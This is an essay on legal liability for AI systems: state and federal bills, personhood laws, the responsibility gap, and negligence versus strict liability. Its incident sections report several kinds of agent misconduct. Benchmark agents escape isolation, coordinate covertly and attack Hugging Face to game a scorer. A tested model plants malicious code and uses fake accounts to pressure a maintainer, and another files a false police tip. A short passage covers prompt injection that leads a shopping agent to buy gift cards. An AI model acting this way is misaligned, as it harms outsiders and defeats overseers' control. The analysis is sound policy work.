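A developer is not liable if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer did not intend, advertise or agree to, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. This is reasonable when an employer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants. It also gives developers a reason to describe their intended uses narrowly, much as the EU's rules on high-risk systems do. But Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* says that a developer can be liable for uses it marketed as well as those in its documents, so a company that promotes its model to recruiters will struggle to avoid liability by excluding recruitment in its terms.

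The law also voids contract terms that would protect a company from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. A large developer therefore could not make a small employer cover the developer's share of the liability. The rule applies only to discrimination, so it does not help the travel firm with a wrong visa answer.

### Laws against AI personhood

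A few states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in statutes that also cover things such as animals or bodies of water. These laws change little for now, because American tort law already treats AI systems as things. But they would stop a court in those states from recognising an "electronic person" with almost no money, which could shield its owner from liability.

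Laws that say a chatbot is not a person do not decide which human or company is liable for its outputs. A state can pass such a law and still let courts treat the chatbot like an employee when they work out what its deployer owes.

### What Congress is considering

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would "classify AI systems as products" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Developers would be liable for defective designs, missing warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety. The bill was in the Senate Judiciary Committee when PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* summarised it. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session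 ends in early January 2027.

The bill is much more lenient toward deployers than the European rules are. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary, a deployer counts as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Putting its logo on somebody else's chatbot would apparently not be enough. Even a deployer that did modify or misuse the system in this way could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. This would suit the travel firm but perhaps not its customer, who would have to sue a large AI company over an error that may have come from the firm's own web page.

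The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterward. That would help families who have not yet sued, but Barnes & Thornburg object, fairly, that companies would face liability under rules that did not exist when they designed their products.

Since the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests, lawmakers have concentrated on harm to third parties. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on 30 September several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability is hard to apply to such attacks because serious crimes usually require intent or recklessness. The user of a rogue agent may have asked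 for something harmless, and the developer may have been careless without being reckless. Civil liability is easier to justify because it can apply to ordinary carelessness.

A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

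The SAFE AI Act's approach resembles an employer's liability for an employee, except that it doesn't matter whether the employee was acting outside the job. The draft specifically covers actions that the developer never wanted. It would not obviously help the travel customer or the families in most of the suicide cases, because the person harmed in those cases was the user, not a third party.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different kind of bill. They discussed a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The commerce secretary might also get the power to ask developers for proof of reasonable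 precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

Victims cannot necessarily sue over a duty that a government department enforces. The version under discussion in September would also have overridden state AI laws. Depending on the wording, victims could lose a protection such as AB 316 and gain only a federal promise to prevent catastrophes.

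### Should the law protect developers?

Some lawmakers want to limit developers' liability instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would give developers immunity from certain civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their model to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails. The immunity would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

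This is the tool framing written as legislation. Lummis argues that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give, and that developers need predictable rules. The bargain has some appeal because the doctor, unlike the developer, knows the patient, and a developer that fears a lawsuit over every diagnosis might refuse to sell to hospitals. The published information could also help doctors choose better tools.

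The argument works best for a task like legal research, where a lawyer can look up each case before filing. It is weaker when the professional can't realistically check the output. If a model finds a pattern in a scan that no radiologist can see, the radiologist can only decide whether to trust the model. Immunity would then protect the one company able to find and fix a fault across thousands of hospitals, and leave the patient dependent on the radiologist's insurance for compensation. A narrower law could grant immunity only for errors that a competent professional would have caught.

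Supporters of limits on liability also argue that they protect innovation. The EU gives this reason for exempting non-commercial open-source software, and the argument is strong there because a volunteer who publishes code for free earns nothing from it to pay damages with. The argument is weaker for a company that sells access to its model and can include the cost of accidents in the price.

### Does a law need a framing?

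Legislators can avoid deciding what a model is by giving duties to the people who develop, deploy or use it. AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used a system, and Colorado's law applies to developers and deployers. Proposals for a chatbot duty of care work the same way. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to require chatbot developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their chatbots for safety, and publish the results.

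Duties like these apply before anyone gets hurt, which matters because compensation may come too late. Character.AI, the company in the *Garcia* case, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney has started the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. A family that wins a large judgment against a bankrupt company may collect very little, while the technology goes to another owner. A duty to test would apply to the next company that offers a chatbot, though it would not guarantee that the chatbot is safe.

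The obvious weakness is that "reasonable" precautions are vague, and a small deployer may find out what they are only when it loses a lawsuit. What counts as reasonable may also depend on how people think of the model. Suppose a law required the travel firm to take reasonable care with its chatbot. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a clerk might expect the firm to give it clear instructions and check its work now and then. Someone who thinks of it as software might expect the firm to run hundreds of test questions after every update. Legislators would not have to choose between these views, but a judge or jury probably would.

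Using an existing legal category also saves legislators work. When the EU called software a product, it could build on forty years of rules about defects, components and defences. A law that invented a new category for AI would have to settle all of that again. Legislators can still combine product rules for injuries with role-based duties for losses those rules leave out, such as discrimination. Europe has roughly the first part of this combination, and Colorado has roughly the second.

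The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Framing | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Covers products new to the market after 9 December 2026 | Product | The manufacturer, including a firm that uses its own brand, and the component maker |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | None | Whoever was careless |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Rejects the AI as the one to blame | Any developer, modifier or user who is liable under other law |
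| Colorado's 2026 law | Duties start 1 January 2027, unless delayed | Duties by role | Developer and deployer, by relative fault |
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah personhood laws | In force | Reject the AI as a legal person | Left to other law |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill, not passed | Product | The developer; a deployer that modifies or misuses the system |
| RISE Act | Bill, not passed | Tool | The professional user |
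| CLAIM Act | Draft | Close to agent | The developer, to third parties |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Close to agent | The developer, to third parties |
| Senators' call of 30 September | Proposal | Mixed | Makers and users |
| Senate duty of care for advanced models | Under negotiation in September | Duties by role | The developer, to the government |
| Chatbot duty of care for minors | Proposal | Duties by role | Developers and deployers |

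## Who answers when a system chooses its own means?

People can take reasonable precautions only against dangers they can anticipate. This is a problem for any law based on reasonable care when a system works out its own way to reach a goal, because the people who set the goal may never have imagined the method.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap created by learning systems. Someone who understands a conventional program can in principle predict what it will do, but a system that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, and eventually neither its maker nor its operator can predict or correct everything it does. Matthias thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

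One reply is that people remain responsible for deploying the system. A driver who falls asleep cannot control the car when it hits a cyclist, but he deserves blame because he kept driving after he noticed he was tired. Philosophers call this tracing, since it traces the blame back to an earlier choice. Likewise, whoever releases a learning system fully controls the decision to release it.

Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen, at that earlier point, roughly what might follow. The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised this difficulty in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), though he was writing about people, not machines. Drivers know the danger of falling asleep at the wheel, but the first engineers to release a new kind of system may have no comparable experience. Tracing therefore narrows the gap but doesn't fully close it.

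Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested another solution in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This makes sense for compensation, because insurers routinely agree to pay for accidents they did not cause. It works less well for blame, because a general who volunteers to be punished for something she could not have prevented looks more like a scapegoat than a culprit. Still, a general who has to accept responsibility in advance will probably ask harder questions about the weapon.

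### The attack on Hugging Face

A large real test of these ideas came in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

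Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the benchmark's designers had unintentionally included flaws that no one could exploit. These agents looked for other ways to pass. They soon found a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

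METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one refused, and in reasoning quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, it described another agent's activity as malicious. These responses make it harder to see the attack as agents simply obeying a reckless order, although OpenAI did give them the goal they were pursuing.

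METR's report is better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI was careless. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and was allowed to redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read the records. Their assignment did not include reviewing OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

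OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set their tasks, so it was the developer, deployer and user at once. Under the tool framing, a developer can usually blame whoever used the tool, but here that was OpenAI too. The benchmark's designers made a mistake about the tasks, but they did not control where OpenAI ran them.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

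California accuses OpenAI of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Attorney General Bonta told reporters that the same simple law applied to a car or a toy (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). But he did not bring a product liability claim, which would have been difficult because OpenAI was testing these models and had not sold them. Product law was a more natural fit for Florida's June lawsuit over ChatGPT, which included claims of both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

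California's case is mostly about what people at OpenAI did. The state alleges that they removed safeguards for testing, used a flawed testing environment, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks beforehand that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. The state also alleges deception, because OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

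The complaint calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction. Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, The Wall Street Journal). California's AB 316 already stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as an excuse.

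Bonta's lawyers nevertheless use the language of agency when it helps them, describing OpenAI's models as prone to "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" in pursuit of assigned tasks. This is consistent with blaming the company. If a developer knows that its models can act this way, it has a reason to build better safeguards and can't use the models' behavior as an excuse when those safeguards fail.

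The attack was apparently one of many. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes a CNBC report in which Bonta said the incidents involved access to other people's networks and websites.

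OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found, and its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, listed the company's steps, such as publishing technical reports and strengthening safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also said that most of the cases were low in severity, with little or no impact (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*). That may be true, and it could explain why OpenAI did not announce them all. But outsiders cannot check it because, according to Bonta, the company has refused to give his office the details.

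The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, return any money or property it improperly obtained and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer separately. Even so, an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

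Public nuisance law fits a case where the damage so far is small but the risk is large. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, while the state fears harm to hospitals and power grids. But courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond familiar problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. A California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021. OpenAI can argue that a risk of future hacking does not yet interfere with anyone's rights.

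Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has separately sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The agents' choice of means may create a gap in liability here. The main offences under that law require someone to act "knowingly", and METR found nothing to suggest that OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. If the agents are not legal persons, their apparent knowledge does not count either. Ayres and Balkin would fill the gap by presuming that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, but a court might hesitate to read that presumption into a criminal statute. Bonta avoids the problem by suing over OpenAI's preparations and promises, which were the work of people.

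### When the tester is not the developer

OpenAI filled every role in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack is a poor guide to cases where different organisations fill those roles. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the episode in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says that no harm resulted.

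The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, which put people outside the test at risk. Whatever was wrong with the model, the institute could have prevented the incident by using a closed network.

When the institute replayed the scenario, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Because the warning did not work, the fault seems to lie partly in how Anthropic had trained the model. If the warning had worked, the institute would have looked careless for leaving out one sentence that could have prevented the attack. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

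Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem. But those models also stated more often that they were in a test, so they might behave differently outside one.

The third incident is less dramatic. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the problem, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to press reports.

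The model needed no hacking skill for this, since anyone can fill in a public form. A person who knowingly gives the police false information can commit a crime, but apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip. The company could still have been negligent if it let the model use live websites without checking what the model sent. A lawsuit would need a victim, though, and a tip that went to spam probably didn't have one. If detectives had questioned an innocent man because of the tip, he would have had a much better claim, and the two months would have mattered.

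| Incident | Who set the goal? | Who chose the means? | Who could foresee this kind of harm? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| UK institute's test | The institute | Claude Mythos 5 | The institute and Anthropic | The institute, by closing the network; Anthropic, in part, through training |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Anthropic, by blocking or checking submissions |

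In all three incidents the model chose the means, but an organisation that knew a lot about AI could have stopped it. Matthias's operator, by contrast, can neither predict nor correct the machine. These organisations could not predict the particular act, but they could decide whether to run the test where the model could reach other people's computers.

### Must anyone foresee the exact act?

A negligence claim usually fails if the harm was unforeseeable, so the outcome depends heavily on how precisely the defendant had to foresee it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would misunderstand a scorer and attack an outside company to learn more about it. But if the defendant only had to foresee that AI might do something bad, every accident is foreseeable and the requirement is useless.

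Courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it happened was. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workers left an open manhole unattended in an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went exploring and a lamp fell in, causing an explosion that badly burned one of them. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held that this didn't matter, because a child who plays with a paraffin lamp may obviously get burned. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), California's Supreme Court similarly said that a judge deciding whether a defendant owed a duty asks whether the defendant's general type of carelessness is likely enough to cause the general kind of harm that occurred.

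The Restatement, the summary of American case law, offers a useful way to choose the right level of detail, which is to identify the risks that made the conduct careless. Handing a loaded gun to a child is careless because the child might shoot somebody. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the injury comes from the gun's weight, not from the risk that made handing it over careless.

By this test, the Hugging Face attack looks foreseeable. If testing skilled hacking agents in a weak enclosure was careless, that was because they might get out and hack somebody, and they did. Their motive was strange, but like the explosion in Edinburgh, it doesn't change the kind of harm. The British test is harder to judge. The obvious risk of testing a hacking model on the open internet is that it will damage computers. If the maintainer had suffered a breakdown because fake accounts harassed him,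 the institute could have argued that this was a different kind of harm. The next tester will find that argument much harder to make, because the institute has published what happened.

Earlier incidents change what people should expect. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner is not strictly liable for its first bite if he had no reason to think it dangerous, but he is strictly liable once he knows that it bites. By late July METR had documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. California's case is stronger for anything OpenAI knew before the tests began on 8 July than for anything it learned afterwards, and METR refers to "precursor activity" from late June.

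OpenAI's reply that every major lab has the same problem both helps and hurts the company. A company can cite its industry's common practice as evidence of reasonable care, though American courts have long held that an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though most tugs did not carry them. But if every lab has seen agents escape, any of them would find it very hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

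Developers' own risk reports have the same effect. California points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company that publishes a frank list of dangers gives future claimants an argument against it, so its lawyers may advise it to publish less. METR's investigators similarly wrote that their findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. This is a real drawback, but ignoring such reports would be worse, since a company could then describe a danger precisely and still claim to be surprised by it. A legal duty to disclose incidents would reduce the problem, because staying silent would no longer be safer for companies.

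### Negligence or strict liability?

Negligence law may be enough to handle the Hugging Face attack. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI had warnings and could have done more. Xinhua reports that the company has since been setting up more isolated testing environments and tightening restrictions on internet access. California courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, since that would discourage people from making them. But an expert could testify that such measures were already available in July.

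If a developer takes every known precaution and its agent still breaks into another company, the victim gets nothing under negligence law. The law professor Gabriel Weil objected to this result in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts tend to look for a specific precaution that the defendant left out, but there may be no known precaution that makes an advanced AI system safe, and the most important decision may be whether to build or release it at all. Weil would treat training and deploying such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, so that developers would pay for the harm however careful they had been.

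The difficulty of proving fault is another reason to favour strict liability. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models and six days of cooperation from OpenAI. The owner of a small website damaged by an agent could not pay for anything similar. Under strict liability, she would still have to show whose agent caused the damage, but not what the developer did wrong.

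Weil also argues that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company. He would therefore add punitive damages to smaller cases that came close to something much worse. Suppose an escape causes $2 million of damage, and one in every thousand similar escapes would cause a $100 billion disaster. If the developer could pay only $20 billion, ordinary damages would give it no financial reason to prevent the other $80 billion of harm. A court would divide that $80 billion by a thousand and add the resulting $80 million to the $2 million in each smaller case.

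This is elegant, but the sum depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand estimate, and a jury would have to choose between experts who disagreed about it by a factor of a hundred. Existing law would also be an obstacle. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The award in this example is also forty times the actual damages, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards of more than nine times will rarely be constitutional.

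Other objections concern strict liability itself. Under the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common use and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. AI agents may not qualify, because more than a billion people use AI and most of what an agent might damage is data. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), see liability as a useful complement to regulation, not a replacement for it, partly because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

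Strict liability could also discourage testing. If a developer had to pay for every accident during testing, it might test less and find out how an agent behaves only after release. Outside testers such as the British institute might stop altogether. Strict liability for released systems would remove much of the developer's reason to skip tests, and a government could promise to cover its own testers' losses.

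Liability rules for animals, which choose their own movements but cannot deserve blame, suggest a way to combine the two approaches. The keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if the cage was excellent, while the owner of an ordinary dog is usually liable only if they knew it was dangerous or were careless. An agent that books restaurants is more like the dog, but an experimental agent that can break into computers and is running without its usual safeguards is much more like the tiger. Strict liability for harm to outsiders seems justified in that case, and the SAFE AI Act draft points in that direction.

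### Agents that spend their users' money

Control is much more divided when the agent belongs to a consumer. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can act without a request, so its user may not have set the immediate goal.

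OpenAI's terms make the user responsible for supervising a Dot and for what it does on the user's behalf. American contract law leans the same way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, allows an "electronic agent" to make a binding contract even if no human reviewed what it did. Despite the name, the official comment treats such an agent as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters had much simpler programs in mind, though, and accepted that courts might have to reconsider as software became more autonomous.

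A shop can therefore usually keep the money, which is fair if it had no reason to suspect a mistake. Whether the user should bear the loss or recover it from OpenAI depends on what went wrong. Suppose the travel customer connects her bank card to a Dot and asks it to book her a holiday.

- She sets a limit of $1,200 and the Dot spends $1,900. OpenAI could have made the software enforce the limit, so the extra $700 looks like its responsibility.
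- She sets no limit and dislikes the expensive hotel it picks. She chose to leave the decision open, and should probably pay.
- The Dot reads a web page containing hidden instructions and buys gift cards for a scammer. Developers have known about this kind of attack for years, and she could not have seen the text.

Her bank may not help in the third case. Federal rules limit consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not if the consumer gave the person who made the transfer access to the account. That exception was written for people who lend a card to a relative. A bank could argue that connecting an account to a Dot is the same thing, and she could reply that she gave access to an assistant, not to a scammer.

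The duty to supervise is reasonable up to a point, because only the user knows what she wants. But a company that sells an agent that works unprompted is not very convincing when it blames the customer for not watching it. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments blamed the user much less when the AI had chosen the harmful means, so jurors may resist the terms even if the user agreed to them.

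If the Dot asked for confirmation before each purchase, the user would regain some control, and the responsibility that goes with it. If it shows her the price, the dates and the refund policy, and she approves them, she is much like the lawyer who signs a filing. But if it sends her thirty requests a day, she will soon approve them without reading, and her approval will be weak evidence that she chose anything. A better design would interrupt her only for purchases that are large, unusual or hard to reverse. OpenAI can build that and she cannot, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible if it doesn't.
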